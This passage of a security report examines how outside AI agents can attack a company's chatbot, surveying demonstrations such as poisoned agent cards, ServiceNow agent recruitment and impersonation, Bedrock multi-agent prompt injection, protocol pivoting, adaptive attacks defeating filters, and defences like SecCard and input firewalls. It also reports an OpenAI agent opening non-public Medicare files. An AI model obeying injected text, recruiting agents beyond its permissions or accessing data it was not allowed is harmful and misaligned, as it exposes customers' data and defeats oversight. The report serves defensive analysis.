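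In *One Agent to Rule Them All*, Cohen, who works for the security company Zenity, blames the same design, in which developers add the text of an outside agent's card to the instructions of the agent that delegates work. He claims that a malicious agent can use it to steal data, disable the system, send users phishing messages and spread to other agents. He also describes how to get the malicious agent installed by exploiting both users' trust in language models and the models' tendency to invent things. His abstract doesn't describe the experiments behind these results, so the demonstrations by LevelBlue and Keysight are better evidence of how the attack works.

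Each attack manipulates the agent that reads the card. An insurer whose chatbot only answers visitors publishes a card but doesn't need to read any, so a poisoned card can't reach its model. The insurer could still lose sales, because a distributor's agent that compares insurers by their cards might send Maria's request to a competitor that planted instructions in its card. The insurer's own systems are at risk if they call outside agents, for example when a claims agent picks a car rental company by reading cards. The insurer could avoid this by having employees choose the rental companies and keeping the free text of the companies' cards out of the model's context.

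Some live agent cards try to steer the agents that read them, but they appear to be rare. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million domains for *We Have All the Cards* and found only 310 valid agent cards. Two reviewers classified 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card, for a cryptocurrency analysis service, instructed agents to make the service their top recommendation. This is more like LevelBlue's rogue agent than the theft Keysight staged. The reviewers judged only the cards' text and did not test how the agents behaved. The search would also have missed cards that companies share privately with partners.

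Guirao Aguilera and colleagues then had nine language models judge the same cards. GPT-5.5 agreed most closely with the reviewers. It caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards, but also flagged 14 harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but flagged almost half of the harmless cards, which would make it hard to use for automatic decisions.

### One agent recruits another

Even if the agent that first reads a hostile message has few powers, it may be able to bring in a more powerful one. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a company that sells security for business software, demonstrated this on ServiceNow, a platform that many companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work. ServiceNow's AI agents, sold as Now Assist, can find each other and share a task even if nobody has put them in the same workflow.

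Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One reads support tickets and sorts them into categories, and the other can read, create and change records. He then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but could not read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket and, in its description, told any agent that read it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into the new one, and to look for another agent if it couldn't do so itself.

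When the administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, it followed the instruction and recruited the second agent. Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of the person who starts the interaction, not those of the person who wrote the text. The agents therefore copied the confidential text with the administrator's permissions, and the ordinary user could read it in his own ticket. In other tests, Costello got an agent to make a malicious user an administrator, and sent data out by e-mail. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

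Three default settings made the recruitment possible. Both language models available to Now Assist customers supported recruitment, agents published to the same chat channel automatically joined the same team, and published agents were visible to their teammates. The attack also required tools that ran without a person's approval. Costello had arranged the agents and permissions himself, and he knew the number of the ticket he wanted. MIT's AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents and their safety information, lists the finding as "risk research, not an incident report".

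An insurer could create the same conditions without exposing any powerful agent to visitors. Suppose its chatbot can only file claims, and the distributor's agent submits Maria's claim with the garage's note attached. The next morning, an employee asks an internal assistant to sort the new claims. If the assistant follows a hidden instruction in the note and can get another agent to change payment details, the breach occurs long after the distributor's agent has disconnected. Costello's test shows that an attack like the one Naik and colleagues measured can also work on a commercial platform with vendor-supplied agents.

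ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the company updated its documentation and e-mailed customers about the risks, but left the feature on by default. ServiceNow had treated a separate impersonation flaw, reported by AppOmni, as a defect and fixed it quickly.

ServiceNow and AppOmni agree about what happened but disagree about who should prevent it. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello as saying that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default options. ServiceNow can argue that specialised agents are useful because they cooperate, and that customers control the settings. Costello wants the feature off until a customer chooses it. AppOmni says the default matters because agents often end up in the same team without the customer realising it. An insurer that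 buys such a platform can't assume it is safe for outside text just because it works as designed. The insurer has to find out which agents can call each other, and with whose permissions.

### An ordinary user and Amazon's agents

Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* is the demonstration closest to the insurer's situation, because a legitimate user of a company's chatbot attacks the agents behind it. A hostile outside agent could have sent the same messages.

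Unit 42 tested Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building applications from several agents, using a sample application that Amazon Web Services provides for training. A supervisor agent received the user's messages and assigned work to three specialist agents, which forecast energy use, advised on solar panels and reduced peak demand. All four ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model with the default instructions. Unit 42 left Bedrock's two relevant safeguards off: an early step that checks and classifies each message, and a filter, called a Guardrail, that can detect prompt attacks.

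Unit 42 first had to learn which of two modes the application used to pass messages on. In one, a supervisor agent reads every message, while in the other, a router sends simple requests directly to a specialist agent and only complicated ones to the supervisor. Unit 42 wrote a test message that got a different reply in each mode. It then asked what the specialists could do. The supervisor's instructions barred it from revealing its tools or the other agents' names, but it gave a general description of the services when asked, and Unit 42 could work out each specialist's role from that.

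With that information, Unit 42 could send messages to a particular specialist. When the supervisor was in charge, the message included an instruction to forward the text unchanged. When the router was in charge, the message only had to look like a request for the right specialist. Unit 42 obtained a paraphrase of one specialist's instructions and a detailed list of another's tools. It also got the solar panel specialist to open a support ticket requesting a refund and free credits for the attacker.

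The fraudulent ticket shows a weakness in the common precaution of giving a chatbot only tools that can't pay anyone. An employee who reviews the ticket may notice that no panel has failed. But if another program or agent pays whatever the ticket orders, the tool for opening tickets is effectively a payment tool. An insurer whose chatbot can only request a refund should therefore check who or what approves the request.

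Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. AWS suggested turning on the Guardrail, and Unit 42 confirmed that this stopped all the attacks. Working with Amazon's security team, Unit 42 also confirmed that properly configured safeguards block the attacks. The attacks are therefore a risk for applications that run without these protections, as the test sample did.

The result doesn't show that the Guardrail would stop a determined attacker. Unit 42 developed its messages against an unprotected application and then checked whether the filter caught them. It doesn't report rewriting them to get past the filter, as a real attacker would. ServiceNow's protection was on during Costello's test and failed. The two products may differ in quality, but the attacks also took different routes. Unit 42's text arrived as a user's message, while Costello's was already in a database record when an administrator's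 agent read it. A filter that works well on chat messages may never check a note in an old claims file, so the insurer would need to test both routes.

### What the researchers sell and recommend

Most of these publications end with advice, often alongside an advertisement. AppOmni (2025) launched AgentGuard, a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents, on 19 November, in the same month that the press reported Costello's finding. The evidence for the advice is usually thinner than the evidence for the attack:

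| Publication | What the company sells | Main advice | Results reported for the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 on session smuggling | Prisma AIRS, which monitors and filters AI traffic | Confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence, check that the conversation stays on topic, verify signed cards, show users what agents are doing | None |
| Unit 42 on Bedrock | Prisma AIRS | Switch on Amazon's safeguards, give agents narrow jobs and few permissions, check the inputs to tools | Amazon's safeguards blocked the attacks; none for the rest |
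| AppOmni | AgentGuard | Require approval for powerful tools, put agents in separate teams, monitor them | None, though it states that the attacks work only when tools run without approval |
| Keysight | CyPerf, a testing product that includes the card attack | Test existing defences with CyPerf | None |
| LevelBlue | Security services | Secure every agent and watch all input | None |

A company's commercial interest is more of a concern in the remedies it emphasises than in its findings. ServiceNow had good reason to dispute Costello's result but confirmed the behaviour. Unit 42's finding about the Guardrail is also more credible because it favours Amazon's safeguard over Palo Alto Networks' own product. On remedies, Costello told AdExchanger that the only way to fix the ServiceNow problem was to involve a human, which he admitted would undercut the automation. His article also recommends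 separate teams, a setting an insurer can change without buying anything. This would not prevent an injection but would limit what it could do.

Some of the advice also needs changing for a company whose chatbot receives outside agents. To keep a conversation on topic, Unit 42 suggests that the client agent store the purpose of its user's original request and compare every later message with it. This works for the financial assistant because its own user wrote the request. The insurer's chatbot can't rely on the first message, because a hostile visitor can write it broadly enough to cover his later requests. The insurer would have to set the purpose itself, for example by accepting requests for quotes over a distributor's connection and rejecting any request to change a bank account, whatever the conversation has been about.

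## Flaws and incidents in deployed systems

A flaw in a product that companies already use is better evidence of danger than an attack staged in a setting researchers chose, even if only a researcher ever exploited the flaw, because it exposes every customer with the affected version. The public record contains several such flaws in chatbots that receive outside agents, but very few cases of anyone being harmed.

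### An e-mail address as proof of identity

In October 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, who also staged the agent-recruitment attack on ServiceNow, found a more serious flaw in the same platform. Anyone on the internet who knew an administrator's e-mail address could impersonate the administrator and have an AI agent create a new administrator account. AppOmni named the attack BodySnatcher. ServiceNow's case closely resembles the insurer's, because ServiceNow had built the vulnerable part to let outside agents connect over A2A.

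ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, matches each message to a fixed workflow, such as resetting a password. An interface called the Virtual Agent API lets it answer people on other platforms, for example employees who write to a bot in Slack. For each outside platform, ServiceNow keeps a record, called a provider, that determines how to authenticate the platform and match its users to ServiceNow accounts. When ServiceNow added support for outside AI agents, it created new providers with two weaknesses:

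- They used the same fixed secret in every customer's system, so anyone who learned it could pose as a legitimate platform at any company where the providers were active.
- They matched a sender to an account by e-mail address alone, without asking for a password or a second proof of identity.

The damage would have been small if the interface had connected only to the old chatbot. An attacker could have messaged a company's support staff in the administrator's name, but the replies would have gone to an address the attacker didn't control.

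The AI agents made the weaknesses far more dangerous. ServiceNow's A2A interface required a login. It converted each message into the Virtual Agent format and put it in the chatbot's queue. Costello worked out that format and sent an equivalent message through the older interface, which didn't require a ServiceNow account. The attack then went as follows:

1. The message contained the shared secret and the administrator's e-mail address, so ServiceNow treated the sender as the administrator.
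2. It called an internal workflow that starts AI agents. The workflow could start any active agent the administrator was allowed to use, even one that the company had never made available in a chat.
3. Costello chose a sample agent that came with the product and could create records in any table. He told it to create a user and make that user an administrator.
4. The agent asked for confirmation before each change. Costello couldn't see the question, but he waited a few seconds and sent his approval, again as the administrator.
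5. He then set a password for the new account through the ordinary reset page and logged in.

Costello gave the agent a plain instruction, and the system had identified the sender as an administrator, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would probably have obeyed. The hidden line in the garage's note is the opposite case, because the identity checks work correctly but the text is hostile. An insurer needs protection against both false identities and hostile text from correctly identified senders.

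The confirmation step failed because the approval came through the same impersonated conversation as the request. The insurer would make the same mistake if its chatbot asked "Do you confirm the new bank account?" and accepted a yes from the agent that requested the change.

ServiceNow rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity. NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, the entry in the American government's vulnerability database, lists this score without an assessment of its own. AppOmni, which sells a product for protecting ServiceNow and so benefits from the claim, calls the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability discovered to date. It says nearly half of its customers in the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, use the two affected applications. That figure doesn't show how many had a vulnerable version.

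Costello reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. Within a week, ServiceNow replaced the shared secret, removed the sample agent and updated most of the systems it hosts. Customers who run the software themselves had to install an update. The public learned of the flaw in January 2026, when CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reported that the company had no evidence of exploitation before the fix. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public record of the flaw, the American cybersecurity agency CISA also lists exploitation as "none". These statements are fairly reassuring because ServiceNow hosts many of the systems and could look for unusual use of the new providers. But an impersonator's actions could look like the administrator's own in an ordinary activity log.

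AppOmni warns that customers may have made the same mistakes in providers or agents they built themselves. It advises them to require a second proof of identity when linking accounts, and notes that changing the setting only works if the linking script performs the check. It also recommends reviewing new agents and switching off unused ones, since the attack only required an agent to be active. Requiring employees to log in through the company's central login page would not have been enough, because an attacker could have told the agent to create another way in.

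Many insurers will have a similar mixture of old and new interfaces. Suppose an insurer puts a strict login on its A2A endpoint, but an older chat plug-in feeds the same chatbot and identifies customers by e-mail address. Anyone who has received an e-mailed invoice from Maria knows that address and could use the plug-in to ask about her policy. To prevent this, the insurer would have to check the sender's identity again at the policy lookup, whichever interface the message came through.

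### Chatbots that anyone can query

An attacker doesn't need to impersonate anyone if the chatbot answers strangers. In their conference talk *Double Agents*, Katchinskiy and Kestenberg (2025) showed how to find and question customer-facing agents that companies had built on commercial platforms. Both do security research at Microsoft, and their main demonstration was against a Google product.

The researchers searched public code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, for the identifiers that web pages use to connect a chat window to a company's agent. Some agents accepted messages from anyone who had the identifier, so the researchers could question them and extract sensitive information from their knowledge bases, the collections of documents they consult for answers.

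Google's Vertex AI Agent Builder had a setting meant to limit a search agent to approved websites. Katchinskiy and Kestenberg got around it by changing a file on their own computer that determines where a web address leads. This kind of check depends on information from the visitor's machine, which the visitor controls. Google replied that it does not treat the setting as a security control. A company that relied on it to protect internal documents had therefore misunderstood its purpose, and could fix the problem by requiring a login or removing the documents.

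The findings also applied to IBM's watsonx, AI features for WordPress and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The talk described an attack method but did not report that criminals had used it. The bypass is simple, which makes the problem worse for companies, although one reviewer dismissed it as too simple to impress a beginner.

An insurer wants strangers to reach its public chatbot, so a visible identifier is not a problem in itself. The risks come from limits that exist only on the web page and from what the chatbot can read. If the page stops a visitor after 20 messages but the server doesn't count them, an agent that contacts the server directly can send an unlimited number. If an employee loads the internal manual for settling claims into the knowledge base, the insurer has in effect made it available to every visitor.

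Microsoft has since added Connected Agents to Copilot Studio, a feature that lets agents interact and share tools. Researchers at Zenity Labs found that its default settings could expose an agent's tools to other agents with little monitoring. eSecurity Planet's *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* advises companies to treat connected agents as public until Microsoft provides stronger safeguards. It also recommends that sensitive tools require the user's own credentials instead of inheriting an agent's permissions. A stranger's agent could then still talk to the insurer's chatbot but could not use the chatbot's access to retrieve a policy.

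### Attacks that cross from one protocol to another

An outside message can also cause harm deeper inside the company after moving from one protocol to another. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, calls this protocol pivoting. According to the French article *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government acknowledged such flaws over five months in 2026.

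The attack begins when a minor agent, such as one that translates or analyses data, receives a hostile instruction. These agents often have weak filters or none. The agent passes the instruction on as part of its normal work, and the next agent carries it out because it trusts the sender. In some cases, the result is request forgery against an internal system.

At the insurer, Maria might submit a garage's note in Portuguese that contains a hidden instruction. The chatbot sends the note to a translation agent, which translates the instruction along with the repair details. If a claims agent accepts everything from the translator as an internal task, it will treat the instruction as authorized, even though no one has stolen a password.

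The two flaws with published severity scores differ greatly. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) gives a score of 2.7 out of 10 to the flaw in a tool from the security company Rapid7, which fixed it in September. A flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases, scored 8, and Google fixed it by restricting the network addresses the tool may contact.

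NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* describes what appears to be the same Google flaw, in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. The tool screened user-supplied text but didn't check where a web request ended up. An attacker, or a hostile instruction in data that an agent read, could supply a path that made the approved site redirect the tool elsewhere. The tool would follow the redirect, even to an internal address. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published the flaw on 31 July in *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) and listed its severity as "high".

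Anyone who can influence the path can exploit this flaw, even without a chain of agents. An agent adds another way to supply the path.

Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec considers protocol pivoting a form of prompt injection. He has a point, because the attack still depends on an agent treating outside text as an instruction. The separate name is useful mainly for drawing companies' attention to messages that pass between protocols. These may go unchecked even when each protocol checks what enters through its own interface.

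*Protocol Pivoting*, a preprint from May 2026, describes attack scenarios that cross between MCP and A2A in both directions. In one, an attacker enters through MCP and exploits the trust between agents to gain privileges through A2A. In the second, a malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one over A2A and reaches tools behind MCP. The second is the insurer's concern, because a distributor's agent would connect over A2A and the policy database might sit behind MCP.

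The accounts of Mohiuddin's work describe proof-of-concept attacks, and none reports that criminals used the flaws. They also don't show that the hostile text first came from another company's agent. At the insurer, an attack would enter through the chatbot, and the internal chain would determine how far it could spread.

### The state of published agent cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues took domains from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and requested an agent card from the standard address on each. They found 310 live cards. The valid cards amount to about one for every 116,000 domains.

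The two reviewers who labelled the cards worked independently and agreed on 300 of the 310. Because most cards were benign, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement, 0.968, and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance from how often each reviewer used each label, about 0.835. The result is 0.80, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Both reviewers labeled the same single card malicious. All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious, and the reviewers settled them by discussion.

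That card's request to be agents' top recommendation stood among ordinary advertising. The study classifies it as ranking manipulation, one of ten kinds of attack that it sorts by purpose:

- **Winning the selection:** instructions to the agent reading the card, exaggerated claims that improve the card's ranking, and text meant to influence a security checker.
- **Misrepresenting abilities:** false descriptions of skills, harmless-looking skills that become dangerous in combination, and skills unrelated to the agent's stated purpose.
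- **Avoiding detection:** look-alike or invisible characters, hostile text buried in a long description, web addresses that lead somewhere unexpected, and missing or contradictory details.

The researchers also built a checker, SecCard, that examines a card before an agent uses it. It first confirms that the required fields are present. A conventional program then looks for warning signs such as commands, superlatives, internal web addresses and hidden characters, and adds up points for each. A separate language model judges the meaning of the text. That model has no tools and no memory, so an injection that fools it can produce a wrong verdict but can't make it send data anywhere.

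The conventional program flagged the malicious card as suspicious because the card combined superlatives with an unsupported claim of 94.7% accuracy. Language models detected the attempt to steer other agents and classified the card as malicious. The program is cheaper to run and immune to prompt injection, but it can't reliably distinguish manipulation from bold advertising.

With so few bad cards online, the researchers created more. They took 60 benign cards and made ten altered versions of each, one for every kind of attack. The results below compare the language-model part of SecCard on the original 310 cards and on this test:

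| Model judging the cards | Bad cards caught online | False alarms online | Altered cards caught | False alarms on the 60 originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | 0.7% | 68.8% | 0.0% |

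The scoring was stricter for the altered cards. A model had to call a malicious card malicious, while online, calling it suspicious was enough.

The false alarm rates are hard to reconcile. The researchers describe the 60 originals as a random sample of the 282 benign cards found online, so a model should raise false alarms at about the same rate on both sets. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 45.7% of the full set but only 15% of the sample, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Until it is explained, the online results are safer to rely on because they cover all the benign cards.

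GPT-5.5 caught every card with ranking manipulation in the altered set, but Claude Opus 4.8 caught 75% and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 65%. The nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of another set of 260 cards, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the study. A company that changes the model behind its checker could therefore lose much of its protection without noticing.

These tests measured whether SecCard recognised hostile text, not whether the text would have fooled a working agent. They also left out attackers who revise a card in response to the checker. Such an attacker might benefit because the language model receives only the first 6 kilobytes of the card's relevant text. If the visiting agent reads the whole card, a hostile line beyond that point would reach it unchecked by the language model. The conventional program might still flag the card, because it looks for unusually long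 descriptions.

SecCard protects an agent that chooses services, so it would help a distributor more than an insurer whose chatbot only answers visitors. Checking visitors' messages would be harder because visitors normally ask the chatbot to do something, whereas a card is a fixed description with little reason to contain commands. GPT-5.5 also took more than four seconds per card, which is acceptable before a new business connection but would be slow for every message in a conversation.

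### Stolen tokens and a visitor that went too far

Drift, owned by the software company Salesloft, is a chatbot that companies use on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. In the Drift case of August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens that Drift used for these connections and copied data from many companies' Salesforce systems. They did not need to converse with a chatbot to do this. Salesloft and Salesforce then revoked the tokens.

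Better instructions for the chatbot would not have prevented this, because a token works for whoever holds it. If the insurer's chatbot comes from an outside supplier, a token stolen from the supplier could expose Maria's policy even if nobody sent the chatbot a hostile message. The insurer can reduce the damage by giving the supplier a token that reads only the fields needed for quotes and accepting it only from the supplier's servers.

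The other case involved a visiting agent but no chatbot. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a web portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had no hostile owner, so the case is evidence that a visiting agent can overstep its limits without anyone intending an attack. It doesn't show how often this happens or how an agent would behave in a conversation with an insurer's chatbot.

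An insurer's contract with an honest distributor does not guarantee that the distributor's agent will use only the functions meant for it. If a test function for reading claims files is still reachable, the insurer should assume that some agent will eventually try it, and the server has to refuse the request whatever the agent's reason for making it.

### Why the incident record is hard to read

As of late 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an outside agent attacking a company's chatbot over an agent-to-agent channel. The nearest claim concerns Microsoft's Connected Agents. Digital Watch's *Hackers abuse new AI agent connections* reports that hackers "allegedly" gained hidden access to business systems, with exploits that included sending unauthorised e-mails. But the article relies on Zenity Labs, whose findings eSecurity Planet presents as a demonstration by researchers, and there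 is no named victim or account from Microsoft to confirm an attack.

One reason for the missing cases may be a lack of targets. The small number of public agent cards suggests that few companies accept A2A messages from strangers, although that count excludes private connections between partners. Criminals may also find it easier to use stolen tokens than to converse with an unfamiliar chatbot.

Attacks may also have happened without anyone recognising them. The Hacker News (2026) describes an experiment in which Microsoft researchers used a poisoned tool description to make an agent send company data to an outsider. Each step looked routine, so a default set-up might not have raised an alarm. The attack went from the tool to the agent using it, the reverse of the insurer's case. Both are hard to detect for the same reason, because an insurer's chatbot that reads out the wrong policy would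 also be using a permitted tool in an ordinary way. Infobae makes the same point about protocol pivoting, where every agent in the chain may be doing the job its owner gave it.

Even a company that suspects an attack may lack the records to confirm it. CYFIRMA's *EXPLOITATION OF MODEL CONTEXT PROTOCOL IN AGENTIC AI DEPLOYMENTS* relays a May 2026 warning from the US National Security Agency that lists missing audit trails among the weaknesses of companies' MCP systems. Suppose the insurer's chatbot includes a neighbour's policy in a reply to the distributor. If the insurer kept only the final reply and a log entry showing that the chatbot's account read the database, it could not tell whether a prompt injection or a programming error caused the leak. It would also need the incoming message, the attached PDF, the tool request and the name of the customer whose permissions applied. In the public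 chat window, it would also need a way to tell that the visitor was an agent.

Suppose *a* attacks have occurred, and each has the same independent chance *r* of being noticed, traced to an outside agent and made public. The chance that none appears in the public record is (1 − *r*)ᵃ. With 50 attacks, that chance is about 61% if *r* is 1%, and about 0.001% if *r* is 20%. Both values of *r* are illustrative, but companies' weak logs and their reluctance to publicise failures make a low value plausible.

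The lack of recorded attacks is therefore weak evidence that occasional attacks do not happen. It is stronger evidence against large, visible attacks, because many customers would notice if their claim payments went to the wrong account. An insurer could learn more from its own records if it stored the original messages and tool requests and regularly checked a sample of them. Without those records, a year with no known attacks could mean that nobody was able to notice one.

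## Experiments on defences

Developers have tried to protect agents from hostile text in three broad ways: training the model or a filter to recognise it, keeping free text away from the model, and using ordinary software to control what the model may do. Many researchers test these defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent doing a job for an honest user comes across an injection in an e-mail, a web page or a file. They report the attack success rate and the share of jobs the agent completes, which they call utility. Both figures matter, because an agent could block every attack by refusing every request.

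In AgentDojo, the attacker controls some of the content the agent reads but not the request it receives. The results therefore apply more directly to Maria's poisoned PDF than to a hostile distributor's agent.

### Filters and training

A filter, also called a classifier or detector, is usually a small model that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Other defences change the main model's input. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Developers can also train the main model on examples of injections, or train it to rank instructions by source, with the company's rules first, then the user's message, then documents.

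Ranking instructions by source is poorly suited to an insurer's chatbot. A2A labels everything in the distributor's message as coming from the user, so a line copied from Maria's PDF would get the user's rank. The insurer could instead present the whole message to the model as a document, but a model that has learned to ignore instructions in documents might also ignore the request for a quote.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of the twelve faced prompt injections, and the other two faced requests for harmful content. The attacks were adaptive, meaning that the attacker changed them in response to the defence. On AgentDojo, the automated attack worked like this:

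1. A language model wrote several versions of an injection.
2. The researchers ran each version against the protected agent and recorded what the agent did.
3. A second model scored each version from 1 to 10 for how close it had come to the attacker's goal.
4. The first model received a selection of earlier versions with their scores and wrote new ones. This continued for up to 800 tries per case.

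The table compares AgentDojo's own fixed attack with the adaptive one:

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jobs completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 39% | 81% |
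| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 59% | 56% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 39% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 71% |

MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, MELON attributes the call to the outside text. PIGuard gave the best protection with Gemini, but it almost halved the share of completed jobs.

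Training models to resist prompt injections did no better. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained this way, had a reported success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the adaptive attack raised it to 96%. Many of the attacks that beat trained models imitated the system's own instructions.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attack tried, at least one person succeeded. The automated attack succeeded in 69% of them.

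### Why fixed attacks mislead

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of cases. A company that tested only the fixed attack would have concluded that the model needed no protection. The fixed attack uses one well-known wording. Developers can train a model to resist it, and a filter can learn to recognise it without learning what makes a text hostile. Many of the successful attacks looked like office procedure. For example, they presented the attacker's action as a required step before the user's job could continue.

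Nasr and colleagues let their automated attack see how confident each filter was, which an insurer would not reveal. In *AutoDojo*, by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), the attacker learned only whether an injection had worked and didn't know which defence was in place. Five of the ten defences they tested had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini, and the adaptive attacker raised that rate against four of those five. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adaptive ones.

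Attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action open, for instance by asking the agent to do whatever a message required. An insurer creates the same weakness if it tells its chatbot to carry out any request from a distributor's agent. Telling the chatbot only to answer questions and give quotes would make an injection less likely to succeed.

A limit of thirty strange requests would often come too late, because when the automated attack beat Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed only 14 tries. Against PIGuard it typically needed 46, but an attacker could make most of those tries on his own copy of the filter, where the limit would not apply.

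Newer models are better at resisting single attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in programming tasks, where indirect injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last figure would have been 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The model therefore seems to resist some attacks consistently, but an attacker who makes a hundred attempts still succeeds more often than not.

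Some recent detectors examine how the model uses a text instead of how the text is worded. The detector in *What Guides the Agent?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds the passage that led to a tool call by using the model's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of its context influenced its output. It then checks whether the source of that passage has the authority to request that call. It caught 93.4% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones.

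Even this false alarm rate would be hard for an insurer to manage. Suppose its chatbot makes 100,000 tool calls a day, 100 of them caused by attacks. The detector would catch about 93 of these but also flag about 6,700 legitimate calls. The detector also needs access to the model's internals, so an insurer that rents its model could use it only if the supplier built it in. Gao and colleagues have not shown how it performs against attacks designed to keep the attention weights inconspicuous.

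A defence can also harm an honest customer when it correctly detects an injection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, found that eight examine the whole context and reject the entire job if they find an injection. With one of these, Maria would lose her quote because of a line that somebody else hid in her PDF. It would be better for her if the chatbot removed the line and priced the van, but only six of the 41 defences try to locate an injection more precisely than a whole message or block of data.

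### Turning sentences into fields

An insurer doesn't have to recognise hostile sentences if its main model never reads them. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) built a system that turns each incoming message into a form. They tested it on the 864 attacks from Gomaa and colleagues, in which a service's agent attacks a user's assistant. The insurer faces attacks in the opposite direction, but the method doesn't depend on which side provides the service.

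The conversion has three steps:

1. A separate language model reads the outside agent's message and fills in a form. The forms have between 112 and 217 possible fields, depending on the subject.
2. An ordinary program deletes any field that isn't on the form and any value that breaks the rules. A star rating, for example, must be a whole number from 1 to 5.
3. The program replaces names, which it can't check against a list, with labels such as "hotel_1". It puts the real names back when the assistant replies.

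In one example, a travel agent offers two hotels and asks for the name of the user's employer, supposedly to find a corporate discount. The form has fields for prices and ratings but none for an employer, so the question never reaches the assistant. Even if a hotel's name were a prompt injection, the assistant would see only a label.

A second firewall protects outgoing data. It makes the user's records less specific before the assistant reads them, so that a home address becomes "Paris area". It never sees the outside agent's messages, which means that a hostile agent can't talk it into revealing more. The results for travel planning with GPT-5 show what each part contributes:

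| Protection | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Share of the plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Less specific records only | 29.3% | 30.8% | 98.8% |
| Form only | 20.7% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% | 95.6% |

The last column comes from the privacy tests. The difference between 1.1% and 3.3% is within the margin of error. GPT-5 completed slightly less work with the firewalls, and the drop was somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 90.5% to 86.7%. Each firewall also adds one language model call per turn.

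An insurer could design a quote form with fields for the vehicle's age and use, the postcode and the deductible. Unlike with a conventional API, the distributor's agent could still write in sentences and the chatbot could still ask for missing details. But the form would leave out Maria's rented sound system unless the insurer had included a field for it. The insurer would have to review the details its form drops and add fields for those that affect the price.

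### What a valid field can carry

A form doesn't stop lies, because a false age for Maria's van is still a valid number. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that a false offer may look more credible without the sales talk, because the assistant has less reason to be suspicious.

About three-quarters of the security attacks that still succeeded steered the user's choices, mostly in insurance conversations. The outside agent proposed real products that fitted the form but that the user didn't need. An insurer would face the equivalent if a visitor made requests that were individually valid but abusive together, such as asking for a thousand quotes to work out the insurer's price list.

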